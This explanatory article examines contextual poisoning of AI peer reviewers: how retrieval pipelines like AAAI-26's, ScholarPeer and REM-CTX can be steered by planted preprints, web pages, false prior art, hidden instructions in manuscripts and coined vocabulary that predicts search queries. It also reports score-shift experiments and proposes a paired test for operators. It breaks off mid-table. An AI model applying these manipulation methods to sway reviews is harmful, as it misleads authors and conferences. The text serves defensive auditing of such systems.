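# Contextual poisoning of AI peer review: how planted material biases the reviewer and how to limit it

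## What an AI reviewer reads and who can add to it

In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers to judge a paper before publishing it. An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that writes such a review or scores the paper. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the first credible machine reviews of whole manuscripts to around 2023. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that two years later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence attached one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track of its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper.

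A reviewer needs knowledge from outside the manuscript to judge whether the idea is new and whether the authors compared their method with the right competitors. Human specialists bring that knowledge with them, but a language model has only what it absorbed in training, which stops at a date. The model behind the AAAI-26 reviews, OpenAI's GPT-5, had a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. The conference reviewed papers from August to November 2025, so the model lacked roughly a year of literature, a long time in machine learning. The designers therefore let the system search. Wu and colleagues recount that ReviewRobot, a system from 2020, had already used outside knowledge by comparing a paper with a graph of facts drawn from a large background collection.

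Search fixes one weakness but creates another, because the review comes to depend on text that the conference did not commission and the paper's authors did not submit. Almost anyone can write some of that text. A model's context is all the text it reads for one task: the instructions, the paper and any fetched material. Contextual poisoning means planting or slanting material in that context to change the model's judgement, without changing the model or the science in the paper.

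### From manuscript to review

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the general technique of fetching documents relevant to a task and placing them in a model's input before it answers. A retrieval-augmented review applies the technique to a submitted paper. Designs differ, but the work usually runs in this order:

1. Software parses the paper, which mostly means turning a PDF into text that keeps tables and formulas intact. AAAI-26 supplied the model with the PDF and a converted text version side by side, because early tests on the PDF alone led to misread equations and tables.
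2. A model draws search queries from the paper. The title and abstract are the usual raw material, and some systems also work from a list of the paper's claims.
3. A search service compares each query with the documents in a corpus (the collection from which it retrieves), ranks them by relevance and returns the top few.
4. A model condenses what came back. It may summarise each document, compare each one with the submission, or merge everything into a short account of the field.
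5. The system assembles the context for the model that will write: instructions, the paper or a summary of it, and the condensed outside material.
6. The model writes the review and, in some systems, a score.

The ranking in step 3 often rests on embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred or more, that a model computes from a passage in such a way that passages about similar things receive similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the usual measure of closeness between a query *q* and a document *d* is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

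sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Top-k retrieval sorts the documents by this value and keeps the *k* highest. The operator chooses *k*.

The formula doesn't measure truth, so a fabricated abstract on the right subject can score as high as a sound one. The list also has a fixed length, so adding a document can remove another. Suppose *k* is 3 and the top three documents for a query score 0.84, 0.80 and 0.77. If someone posts a new document that scores 0.79, it takes third place, and the document at 0.77 drops out of the model's input even though it hasn't changed.

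Operators often do not control this step. The three systems described below send their queries to OpenAI's web search tool, Google Search and the Semantic Scholar database. Such services typically combine textual similarity with other signals and do not publish their full method. An operator can log the results but will have trouble explaining why the service returned them.

Step 4 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. When a model merges ten documents into two paragraphs, a claim from a single unrefereed page can look the same as a claim from nine journal articles, unless the summary cites the sources for each sentence.

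### Three designs

The AAAI-26 system passes each paper through five stages, on story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. Only the significance stage has web search. The prompt for that stage instructs the model to look for closely related work published at leading venues and to disregard preprints. The model uses what it finds to judge novelty and spot missing comparisons. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* describes several rounds of keyword search, with the results of each round helping to choose the next keywords. Each stage receives the results of all earlier stages, so the search findings are still in the context when the model writes the review. The outside text in this design consists of the search results and then the model's own account of them.

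When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot in May 2025, it ruled out numerical ratings and automated decisions to accept or reject, and the finished reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Planted material that distorted the search stage could therefore affect a decision only through the people who read the review. In a survey by Biswas and colleagues, 13.8% of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. The respondents were volunteers and, as far as is known, nobody had tried to mislead them, but the figures suggest some buffer between a bad AI review and a bad decision.

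The significance stage, which has search, seems worth having. Biswas and colleagues inserted 154 errors that bore on significance into published papers. A reviewer working from a single prompt caught 26% of them, the significance stage 53% and the finished review 45%. The single-prompt reviewer lacked the separate stages as well as search, so the improvement can't all be attributed to search. The drop from 53% to 45% shows that some of what the significance stage finds never reaches the final review. Presumably a planted falsehood that the stage caught would sometimes be left out too.

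The pilot's quality checks looked for the AI reviewer's own mistakes. A self-critique stage rereads the draft review against the paper and flags unsupported claims and incomplete citations. Afterwards the team checked 100 sampled reviews, containing 1,356 citations, for invented references. One citation gave the wrong venue, and none was invented. That is a good result against hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up plausible facts. But the check would not catch a real document with false contents, since the document exists and the citation to it is correct. AAAI's published answer on hidden prompts and data poisoning concerns attacks within manuscripts, and the overview does not discuss hostile pages that the search might return.

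*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a research system from Google, gives outside text a much larger role. It splits the work among several agents, which are separate model calls with separate jobs. One agent identifies the paper's sub-domain from the abstract and runs an initial search. It then looks for gaps in the results and searches again for recent preprints and concurrent work. Filters limit the results to leading conferences and the preprint server arXiv, and to work that appeared before the paper's submission date. Another agent, the historian, compresses the results into a chronological "domain narrative". A third, the baseline scout, runs its own search for the strongest existing methods and lists those the paper left out. Further agents turn the narrative and the list into sceptical questions about the paper and answer them, using live search for the questions on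 novelty. The writing agent receives a summary of the paper, these questions and answers, and the venue's review guidelines.

In the published example, the submission is about estimating the effects of continuous treatments, such as drug doses. The historian's narrative traces the field from 2020 onwards and then sets out what would make a new contribution significant. It rates another network of a familiar type that slightly beats an older method on tabular data as low significance, and provable separation of certain causal factors as high. The scout's output lists three missing competitors and two missing datasets. The system therefore uses the retrieved literature both as a source of facts about prior work and to set the standard for judging the paper. Someone who could slant the narrative could bias the review without mentioning the submission.

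ScholarPeer does issue a score, and Goyal and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.43 between its predicted decision scores and human rankings on a test set of 1,786 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They also removed components one at a time and compared the resulting reviews with those of a rival system on 200 papers. The full system won 85% of the comparisons. It won 81% without the historian, 79% without the literature search, 76% without the baseline scout and 59% without the question-and-answer engine. Another language model judged the comparisons, so these numbers measure how much each component improves a review by that model's judgment. They don't directly measure how much a corrupted component would damage a review, though a component that contributes little when uncorrupted can probably do only limited harm.

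*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) goes a step further and gives the reviewing model a ready-made opinion of the manuscript's novelty. A language model generates keywords from the title and abstract and uses them to search Semantic Scholar. The system then assesses the manuscript's novelty against each article found, and another model summarises those assessments. The reviewing model, which is fairly small at 8 billion parameters, receives this summary and descriptions of the manuscript's figures as "auxiliary context".

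The design is distinctive in how it trains the reviewing model. The model learns by reinforcement, meaning that it receives a numerical reward for each review and shifts towards reviews that score higher. Part of the reward measures agreement with the novelty assessment. A classifier picks out the sentences that bear on the assessment, and this part of the reward is the share of them that do not conflict with it. If four out of five such sentences do not conflict, the reward is 0.8. If the review contains no such sentences, it is zero. This part adds at most one point to a quality reward that runs from zero to nine, so its influence is small, but it rewards consistency with the assessment whether or not the assessment is right.

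The results are mixed. During training, agreement with the novelty assessment tended to rise as criticism fell, which fits the worry. But the trained model's finished reviews agreed with the assessment less than the untrained base model's did, because they were more critical. When Taechoyotin and Acuna included the model's reasoning in the measurement, agreement was at least as high as the base model's. The assessment evidently enters the reasoning even where the final text departs from it. The output they describe is review text, and their scores apply to the review, not the paper.

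For an auditor, the form in which outside text reaches the model probably matters more than its quantity. The AAAI-26 model receives search results and comments on them in the same stage. ScholarPeer's writing agent receives answers based on a narrative that is itself based on search results. REM-CTX's reviewing model receives a verdict. Each additional processing step removes a chance to notice that a source was odd. A score also gives an attacker a number to manipulate, though the operator can test that number. Wu and colleagues list other systems that use outside text, including MAMORX, which queries scholarly databases through a dedicated agent, and ReviewRL, which builds its context by retrieval.

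### Where contextual poisoning begins and ends

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contextual poisoning" and simulates the attack by giving AI reviewers slanted summaries of a paper's research field. It classes the attack as contamination of training data. Contextual poisoning is worth separating from training-data contamination because an operator would respond to the two in almost entirely different ways.

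Training-data poisoning alters what a model learns. The attacker plants documents, waits for a developer to collect them, and hopes that the effect survives training. If it does, it persists in every later task, and the remedy is to retrain or replace the model. Contextual poisoning acts only while the planted material is in the context. An operator who removes the document and runs the review again gets a review free of its influence, provided that no stored summary still contains the document's claims. The model in the AAAI-26 pilot had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so a preprint planted in the spring of 2025 could have reached a review only through the search tool. The same document can serve both kinds of attack, first as a search result and a year or two later as training data for the next model.

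Authors can also rewrite the paper itself by inflating the abstract, adding decorative mathematics or trimming caveats. AI reviewers may well respond to these changes, but human reviewers can see them and object. Contextual poisoning instead leaves the paper that humans read unchanged and alters material they mostly never open. Hidden instructions, meaning text in the submitted file that is addressed to the model and that human readers don't notice, also count as contextual poisoning even though they are inside the paper. They add nothing to the science, and investigators have already found them in real preprints.

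Poisoning is harder to distinguish from ordinary scholarship. Researchers post preprints, write surveys that favour their own approach, and publish results that make a competitor's paper look less new. A reviewer should take account of real prior work, and a paper that loses its claim to novelty because of an honest earlier publication has not been attacked. The clear cases of poisoning involve deception about the documents themselves, such as reporting work nobody did, giving a false date, or using several names to make one author look like several independent ones. A sincere but one-sided survey has the same effect on the model as a cynical one. An operator cannot sort them by motive and probably should not try. The useful test is whether the review's conclusions would hold with a fairer sample of the literature.

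### Who can write to the context

The table lists the main ways planted material can reach an AI reviewer. The entries describe common practice, but access rules vary between services and change over time, so an auditor should check the rules of each service a system uses.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Cost | Would a human reviewer see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted file | The paper's authors | Almost nothing | Yes for ordinary text; no for text hidden by colour, size or metadata |
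| Preprint servers | Registered authors, subject to moderation and sometimes to endorsement by an established author | Usually no fee; the labour of a passable paper, and a name on the record | Only by searching for the document or following a citation |
| Abstract databases | Mostly indirect: publishers, preprint servers and web crawlers supply the records | The cost of getting a document into one of those feeds; altering someone else's record takes special access | Rarely, since people tend to open the paper and not the stored record |
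| Web pages | Anyone | Cheap to publish; the effort goes into ranking well in search | Only by opening the page |
| Stored summaries | The operator directly; indirectly, anyone whose document goes into the summary | Low by the indirect route; direct changes need access to the system | No, unless the operator discloses the summary |
| Example reviews in the prompt | The operator; also past reviewers, if the operator takes examples from a public archive | Low for someone who already writes reviews, but selection is hard to foresee | No, because operators tend to keep prompts private |

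Operators of language models often put a few examples in the prompt to show the format and tone they expect. In a reviewing system, these are example reviews, and they also show the model how harsh to be and which faults to treat as serious. A set drawn from unusually severe reviewers could bias every review that follows, even if the examples contain no false statements.

Stored summaries can affect more papers than anything else in the table. ScholarPeer, as published, builds a new narrative for each paper, at a total cost of about $1.20 a review. An operator who handles thousands of submissions could save money by storing one narrative for each sub-domain and reusing it, but one bad source could then affect every paper in the sub-domain until someone rebuilds the narrative.

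The submitted file is still the easiest route for an attacker. Wang and colleagues rate invisible prompt injection, their name for hidden instructions, as low in difficulty and high in concealment. They rate data contamination as equally well concealed but of medium difficulty. These ratings are qualitative judgements, not measurements, and the contamination entry covers training data as well as online sources. They also state that no confirmed attack has specifically targeted datasets of academic papers. Since there is no known incident in peer review, concern about planted literature rests on how the systems work, on simulations and on attacks in other domains. The absence of cases is less reassuring than it would be for hidden text, which anyone can find by inspecting a file, because an attack through planted literature would be hard to recognise.

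### Aims, and how well an attacker can take aim

The most obvious aim of planting documents is to get one's own paper a better review. Useful documents for this would describe the problem the paper addresses as important and unsolved, or make competing methods look weaker than they are. They don't need to mention the paper, and would look more suspicious if they did.

The natural way to get a rival's paper rejected is to plant false prior art, a document that wrongly makes the paper's contribution look already published. A milder attack is to plant a supposedly essential competing method or dataset, so that a component like ScholarPeer's baseline scout reports its absence from the paper as a flaw. If a venue accepts a roughly fixed share of submissions, hurting close competitors may also slightly help the attacker's own paper. People with no rival in mind also have a reason to manipulate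 the baseline scout, because if an AI reviewer tells every author in a sub-domain to compare with a certain method, that method's inventor gains citations.

Wang and colleagues describe attacks on a whole field. An attacker could slowly corrupt a citation database or a repository of abstracts so that reviews come to favour or suppress particular lines of research, or create networks of fictitious accounts whose papers cite one another to fake a consensus. These attacks take patience and coordination and do little for any single paper, so they would suit someone with a lasting stake in a research programme, such as a company, more than an author facing one deadline.

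All of these work only if the search finds the planted document. Authors have an unusual advantage here when the paper under review is their own, because they wrote the text the queries come from. REM-CTX derives its keywords from the title and abstract, and ScholarPeer starts from the abstract. The AAAI-26 system searched using its own analysis of the paper's problem and claimed innovations, both of which the authors had stated. An author can give the same abstract to any capable language model, ask for search terms, and run them through Google or Semantic Scholar, which are both public. These terms will not match the reviewer's queries exactly, but they do not have to. Authors also choose their vocabulary. If they coin a new name for a method or problem, few other documents will use it, so a planted page that does will have little competition in the search results.

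AAAI withheld the exact prompts of its system to make targeted attacks harder. Attackers can't see the wording of the instructions, but they can still see the abstract the system applies them to. AAAI also kept authors from running a paper through the system before submitting it, which may be a more useful precaution. Some reviewing tools do allow this. Stanford's Agent Reviewer, one of the systems Goyal and colleagues compare with ScholarPeer, works in an ordinary browser, so an author can try a draft there and see which works the review cites.

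Targeting someone else's paper is harder because the attacker needs the abstract early enough to act. The abstract may be public if the authors have posted a preprint. A system that accepts only literature from before the submission date excludes anything planted later, as long as the dates are accurate. Not every system enforces this limit. According to the language model that served as judge in the same comparison, the Stanford tool frequently cited papers from months or years after the cutoff, which would let an attacker plant a document while the review was pending.

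An attacker also can't predict exactly what the reviewer will read. ScholarPeer runs its model with some randomness, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that repeated runs follow slightly different paths through the literature. The AAAI-26 search chose later keywords partly from earlier results, so its third round is harder to predict than its first. An attacker can only improve the odds that a planted document is found, and those odds are probably best for documents close to the central terms of the abstract, since every search path starts there.

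## Measuring how far background material moves a review score

How far a planted document can change a review once the search retrieves it depends on how strongly the reviewing model responds to background material. An operator can measure this by scoring the same paper with and without the material. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with two reviewing models, which responded differently. The largest average shift they found was about a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

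### The field-summary experiment

Wang and colleagues randomly selected 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 from each of the conference's four outcomes: oral presentation, spotlight, poster and rejection. They converted the PDFs to structured text and removed details that could reveal the authors' identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 then scored the papers from 0 to 10 in three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model received only the paper. In the other two, it also received a summary of related work that presented the field as either flourishing or stagnant.

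One example in the study's preprint uses the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The favourable summary describes a field that is maturing fast and spreading across language tasks. The unfavourable one describes progress as incremental and of doubtful practical value. Neither cites a competing paper, reports a result or mentions the submission. A sincere researcher could have written either one, depending on mood, so the manipulation is almost entirely in the tone.

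We subtract each paper's baseline score from its score with a summary, and the shift is the mean of these differences across the 100 papers. The table gives each mean shift with its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true average shifts that fit the data. It also includes three other manipulations that Wang and colleagues tried on the same papers.

| Change to what the model reads | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
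|---|---|---|
| Summary calls the field flourishing | +0.16 (+0.02 to +0.29) | +0.03 (−0.11 to +0.16) |
| Summary calls the field stagnant | −0.06 (−0.21 to +0.10) | −0.31 (−0.46 to −0.17) |
| Note that the paper comes from a leading laboratory | +0.21 (+0.12 to +0.29) | +0.29 (+0.21 to +0.38) |
| Note that the paper comes from a lesser-known institution | −0.85 (−0.97 to −0.74) | −0.59 (−0.70 to −0.47) |
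| Key claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Key claims reworded neutrally | −0.03 (−0.11 to +0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to +0.01) |
| Key claims reworded boldly | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |
| Confident rebuttal without evidence | +0.42 (+0.35 to +0.48) | +0.65 (+0.58 to +0.71) |

Only two of the four field-summary intervals exclude zero. Gemini's scores rose by 0.16 after the favourable summary, and GPT's fell by 0.31 after the unfavourable one. Both effects are much smaller than the largest in the table. A note saying that the paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered GPT's scores about twice as much as the unfavourable summary did, and it lowered Gemini's by more than five times the amount that the favourable summary raised them.

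The comparison is imperfect. The note about the paper's origin concerned the paper itself and appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. The rebuttal came after the model had written its criticisms, and the preprint's sample rebuttal asks the reviewers to raise their scores. Scores rose for 81% of papers according to the article's text and for 89% according to a figure caption; none fell. A paragraph about the state of a field applies much less direct pressure, so it's a little surprising that it changed GPT's scores at all.

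*Prestige over Merit* (2025) supports the prestige result. This audit used language models to simulate editors and reviewers, and assigned author identities at random to papers from the physical, biological and social sciences. Identical papers had a significantly higher risk of rejection when they carried a low-prestige affiliation. Even if the manuscript is anonymised, a reviewer with web search may find the submission's own preprint, which lists the authors' names and employers. Web search could therefore introduce one of the largest distortions in the table without any attacker.

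Unlike the field-summary probe, the rewording probe has a placebo, neutral rewording, which hardly moved the scores. This suggests that rewriting a paper's claims has little effect in itself, and that the drop after cautious rewording comes from the caution. That interpretation needs care because, although Wang and colleagues describe the scores for bold wording as nearly identical to the baseline, GPT lowered its scores almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording.

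### Reading the intervals

Wang and colleagues put the summaries straight into the model's context rather than having the system retrieve them, and they call the test a practical proxy for retrieval poisoning. In a working system, a slanted document would have to rank high enough in the search, survive condensation, and compete with honest documents that described the field differently, all of which would probably weaken its effect. But the summaries contained no specific falsehood about earlier work. Planted claims of that sort can flip a verdict in automated fact-checking, and one might affect a review's judgement of novelty much more strongly than tone does. An attacker could therefore achieve larger or smaller shifts than those measured. The results apply most directly to designs like ScholarPeer, which relies on a written narrative of the field.

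The more serious problem is that the article describes no condition with a neutral summary, only reviews with a slanted summary and reviews with none. Any added paragraph makes the input longer and draws attention to the surrounding literature, which might by itself make a model stricter or more generous. Part of GPT's drop of 0.31 could therefore be a response to having a summary, whatever its slant.

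The published figures can partly separate the effect of a summary's tone from the effect of including a summary at all. Both slanted conditions include a summary, so comparing them cancels any effect that doesn't depend on tone. The gap between the favourable and unfavourable conditions is 0.22 points for Gemini and 0.34 for GPT. This is decent evidence that tone matters, at least for GPT, although calculating the uncertainty around these gaps requires paper-by-paper data. The GPT result also has another possible explanation. Suppose a neutral summary would have lowered GPT's scores by 0.14. Then the favourable tone raised them by 0.17 and the unfavourable tone lowered them by 0.17, and GPT only appears to resist praise because the baseline has no summary. The results fit both this reading and the one Wang and colleagues prefer, in which GPT lowers its scores in response to unfavourable summaries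 but doesn't raise them in response to favourable ones.

Testing two models with two summaries makes four comparisons, and each additional comparison raises the odds that at least one result is a fluke. The interval for Gemini's gain implies a standard error (the uncertainty of the mean) of about 0.069. The gain is 2.3 times that, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. If there were no true effect, chance would produce a shift at least this large about one time in fifty. The Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for multiple comparisons by multiplying the p-value by the number of comparisons, raises it to about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. GPT's drop is more than four standard errors from zero, so its p-value stays well below the cut-off after the same correction.

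That leaves one solid effect out of four, which is hard to reconcile with the caption's claim that favourable context "consistently" lifts scores. For GPT, the best estimate of that lift is +0.03, and the interval extends well below zero. The evidence also doesn't establish that the two models respond differently to praise. The difference between +0.16 and +0.03 is about 1.3 standard errors, if the two estimates are independent. The models differ more in their response to the unfavourable summary, by about 2.3 standard errors.

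Some of the inconsistency comes from the article's history. The first preprint, from November 2025, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its only reviewer and presented the test as a proxy for poisoning a model's training data. The January 2026 version added GPT 5.1 and presented the same test as retrieval poisoning. In that version, Wang and colleagues reported GPT's shift after the favourable summary as +0.10, again with an interval that included zero, and their caption already contained the word "consistently". The journal article of February 2026 revised the figure to +0.03 and added the results for the unfavourable summary to the table, but kept the caption. Readers who first saw the study as a preprint may have thought the results were more consistent than the final table shows.

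The preprint also reports Gemini's average scores, which the final table omits. They were 8.39 out of 10 at baseline, 8.54 with the favourable summary and 8.33 with the unfavourable one. The baseline average is very generous, given that ICLR rejected a quarter of the papers. It leaves little room for scores to rise, so the favourable summary might have raised them by more than 0.16 if Gemini had used more of the scale.

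Wang and colleagues also state that the effect persisted across all four categories of paper quality. But with 25 papers in a category, the interval around a mean shift would extend about 0.29 points to either side, more than Gemini's whole effect. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether weak papers are more exposed than strong ones, which matters to an operator concerned about borderline submissions.

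### When the reviewer ignores its own search

Retrieved text may also have almost no influence. Liu and Zhai (2026) found a case of this in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, which tests automated ways to rate a paper's novelty. One of them, a 2024 method called RAG-Novelty, retrieves the ten abstracts most similar to the submission from a collection and prompts a language model for a novelty score from 1 to 10.

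They compared RAG-Novelty's scores with the novelty ratings that human reviewers gave at ICLR in 2022 and 2023. For technical and empirical novelty separately, they took the 100 highest-rated and the 100 lowest-rated papers on which the reviewers closely agreed. RAG-Novelty's rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 no relation, was 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty. None of the seven other systems got above 0.18. An operator might well have credited the retrieval for these results.

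Liu and Zhai then replaced each paper's retrieval summary with one from another paper chosen at random and rescored every paper. The correlation for technical novelty went from 0.689 to 0.676, and the one for empirical novelty from 0.578 to 0.581. Both should have fallen sharply if the scores depended on the literature around the submission. The model apparently based its scores on the title and abstract and made almost no use of the search results.

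RAG-Novelty's scores respond weakly to changes in its collection because the model never reads the retrieved abstracts. The retrieval summary gives it only their average similarity and average publication date. Even adding an exact copy of the submission to the collection lowered the novelty score for only 28% of papers and left it unchanged for 53%. Liu and Zhai got similar results when they repeated their tests on one topic with a different language model, so they attribute the insensitivity to RAG-Novelty's architecture.

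Systems that read the retrieved text behave differently. The novelty check in the AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024, gave 70% of papers a lower novelty rating after an exact copy of the paper was added to the collection. OpenNovelty, a 2026 system that compares each contribution a paper claims with the documents it finds, identified the copy as prior work every time in a test on 100 papers. It still flagged prior work in 76% to 78% of cases when Liu and Zhai scattered the paper's claims across several other documents, and it raised no false alarms in 99 control runs.

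An operator therefore can't just aim for less sensitivity, because it matters what kind of text moves the score. RAG-Novelty would be very hard to poison through planted abstracts, but its search contributes almost nothing. OpenNovelty responds to a copy as a conference would want when the earlier paper is real, but an attacker with false prior art would presumably count on the same response. A good reviewer should react strongly to a genuine earlier publication of the same idea and hardly at all to a change of adjectives in a summary of the field.

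The swap test is easy to run and worth running, but it can miss the effect in the field-summary experiment. A correlation depends on the relative positions of the scores, so if a negative summary lowered every paper's score by 0.31 points, the correlation with human ratings would not change. A random swap also introduces no slant, because it replaces one ordinary summary with another. The test shows whether retrieval carries information about the particular paper, but measuring bias requires comparing the scores themselves.

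### A paired test for an operator's own system

Results for Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 don't apply to other models, or even to the same models with different instructions, so each operator has to repeat the measurement. Five conditions, or arms, are enough to separate the effects that the published experiment combines.

| Arm | What the model reads besides the paper | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
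| No context | Nothing | Baseline for all other arms |
| Neutral | A factual summary of the field | With no context: the effect of having background at all |
| Positive | The same facts in favourable language | With neutral: the effect of praise |
| Negative | The same facts in unfavourable language | With neutral: the effect of criticism |
| Irrelevant | A neutral summary of an unrelated field | With no context: the effect of extra text |

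The irrelevant arm is easy to leave out, but another result from Liu and Zhai shows why it is needed. They tested a tournament in which a language model repeatedly compares two papers and predicts which one a conference accepted. Among papers on code generation, a submission's rank fell in 71% of cases after they inserted an exact copy of it, and in 73% of cases after they inserted an unrelated paper. Without the unrelated paper, the drop would have looked like duplicate detection rather than a reaction to any insertion.

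The test itself can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model version, the instructions and the decision threshold, and choose the main comparison in advance. Negative against neutral is a sensible choice for most operators.
2. Select papers that resemble real submissions, with plenty near the threshold. Recent ones are better, because a model may have seen older papers and their fate in training.
3. Write the summaries before looking at any scores. Keep length, facts and position in the prompt the same across the slanted and neutral versions, and prepare several wordings of each so that the result doesn't hang on one phrase.
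4. Run every paper through every arm in random order, and run the neutral arm a second time to see how much scores vary when nothing has changed.
5. For each paper, subtract the neutral score from the negative score. Report the mean of these differences with its interval, and count the decisions that changed.
6. Repeat the main comparison with the slanted text placed as a document in a private copy of the corpus, so that it has to pass through search and condensation. Test documents should never go onto a public server, where other people's systems could retrieve them.

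Comparing the results of steps 5 and 6 shows how much protection the pipeline gives. If a slanted summary moves the score by 0.3 when it goes straight into the prompt but by only 0.05 when it starts out as one document among many, the search and condensation stages are removing most of its effect. If the two figures are close, those stages give little protection.

Whole-number scores make small effects hard to see. RAG-Novelty's score did not change on more than half of the papers in nearly every test, and a model may print 6 in both arms even though the probability it assigns to 7 has changed. Liu and Zhai avoided this problem with the AI Scientist's yes-or-no check by reading the probability that the model assigned to the verdict. Many current commercial services don't provide these probabilities, so the practical substitute is to average several runs.

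Testing a system that gives no score, like the one in the AAAI-26 pilot, requires a different outcome measure. For example, raters who don't know which arm a review came from could record whether the review disputes the paper's novelty and how many serious weaknesses it lists.

#### How many papers

The required number depends on how much the differences vary from paper to paper. The published intervals give an idea of that. For 100 papers, the standard deviation of the differences is 10 times the standard error, and the standard error is half the width of the interval divided by 1.96. For GPT's drop after the unfavourable summary, half the width is 0.145, so

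*s* = 10 × 0.145 / 1.96 ≈ 0.74

The other three comparisons give values between 0.69 and 0.79. To detect a true mean shift Δ with 80% power (that is, to find a significant result four times out of five) at the 5% level, a test needs about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / Δ)²

papers. With *s* at 0.74, that comes to about 168 papers for a shift of 0.16 and about 45 for a shift of 0.31. An operator who gives equal weight to four comparisons and applies the Bonferroni correction would need about 240 and 64.

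By the same calculation, the 100-paper experiment by Wang and colleagues had only about a 58% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.16. Two of its four results are null, but neither is good evidence that the effect is absent.

Repeated runs reduce the number of papers needed, but not the total number of reviews. The variance of the differences (the square of *s*) has two parts: real variation in how papers respond, and random variation between runs. Averaging *r* runs in each arm divides the random part by *r*. Suppose, for illustration, that scores for identical input vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. A difference between two single runs then contains 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 of random variance, out of a total of about 0.55. With four runs per arm, the random part falls to 0.08, the standard deviation of the differences falls from 0.74 to about 0.55, and a test for a shift of 0.16 needs 95 papers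 instead of 168. But the two arms now require 760 reviews instead of 336. Adding papers is therefore better if they are available. Repeated runs are worthwhile when suitable papers are scarce, or when the operator wants to know what happened to one particular paper.

The experiment is affordable either way. Running five arms on 168 papers would cost roughly $1,000 at ScholarPeer's published price of about $1.20 a review.

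### From a mean shift to a decision

An average shift in score does not show how many authors would receive a different decision. Suppose that a reviewer gives whole-number scores, and that after an unfavourable summary 48 of 100 papers lose a point, 17 gain one and 35 keep the same score. The mean shift is −0.31 and the standard deviation is about 0.74, which matches the GPT result, and nearly two thirds of the papers have a different score. This is only one pattern that fits the published figures, and some of the changes would be ordinary variation between runs, but it is very different from a uniform deduction of a third of a point.

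The count of flipped decisions therefore belongs next to the mean, broken down by direction so that any imbalance is visible. If 12 papers go from accept to reject and 3 go the other way, random flipping, which should be about equal in both directions, would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 3.5% of the time. The second run of the neutral arm shows how many flips to expect from randomness alone. If that number is large, the reviewer's decisions are unreliable even without poisoning.

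A rough calculation shows what a shift of −0.31 could do at a threshold. It rests on assumptions that do not come from the experiment:

- The AI score alone decides, and the venue accepts every paper above a fixed threshold.
- Without any manipulation, 30% of papers are above it.
- Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point.
- Every paper loses exactly 0.31 points.

Under these assumptions the acceptance rate falls from 30% to about 20%, so out of 1,000 papers, nearly 100 that would have been accepted are rejected. The two ends of the interval for GPT's drop, −0.17 and −0.46, give acceptance rates of about 24% and 16%. The spread of the scores matters as much as the shift. If the standard deviation is half a point, as it might be with a reviewer that gives nearly everyone an 8 or a 9, the rate falls to 13%. If it is a point and a half, the rate falls only to 23%.

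Human reviewers dilute the effect. If the AI score is one of four in an average, and the average has a standard deviation of one point, the shift shrinks to about 0.08 points and the acceptance rate falls from 30% to 27%. That is still about 26 fewer papers accepted in every 1,000. Influences on individual reviews do seem to affect decisions at real conferences. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) studied ICLR 2024 and found that reviews people wrote with AI assistance raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. The study did not involve planted material.

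Most large venues accept a roughly fixed share of submissions instead of using a fixed threshold, so if every paper lost 0.31 points, the same papers would be accepted. A slant does damage when it affects only some papers, as it would if it were in the background summary for a single sub-field. That sub-field's acceptance rate would fall roughly as in the calculation above, and papers from other sub-fields would take the lost places. The conference's overall acceptance rate and average score would barely change, so an operator has to break the figures down by sub-field to see the effect.

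## How planted documents are retrieved and change a verdict

In the field-summary experiment, researchers put slanted text directly into the prompt. Someone who plants a document in a public collection can't do that and must rely on a search to retrieve it. Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a corpus so that a search returns them and they steer the output. Since 2024, researchers have tested it mainly on systems that answer factual questions, and more recently on systems that check facts. In many of these tests, a single planted passage among several genuine ones changed the output. None of the experiments described below attacked a system that reviews papers, so their results apply only indirectly to peer review.

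### Two conditions for a planted document

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for a planted text to work. Under the retrieval condition, the text must rank among the *k* documents that the search returns. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer once the text is in its context. They checked the generation condition by showing a model the planted text on its own. An attacker can do this without seeing the rest of the corpus, but the check leaves out the genuine documents that may be retrieved with the planted text and influence the answer.

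Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. A text that only repeats the query will rank very high but gives the model nothing to act on, while a persuasive argument in unusual vocabulary may never reach the model. Suppose a paper proposes to detect faults in wind-turbine gearboxes from sound recordings, and an AI reviewer retrieves the four documents below, whose scores are invented.

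| Document | Similarity to the query | Among the top 4? | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
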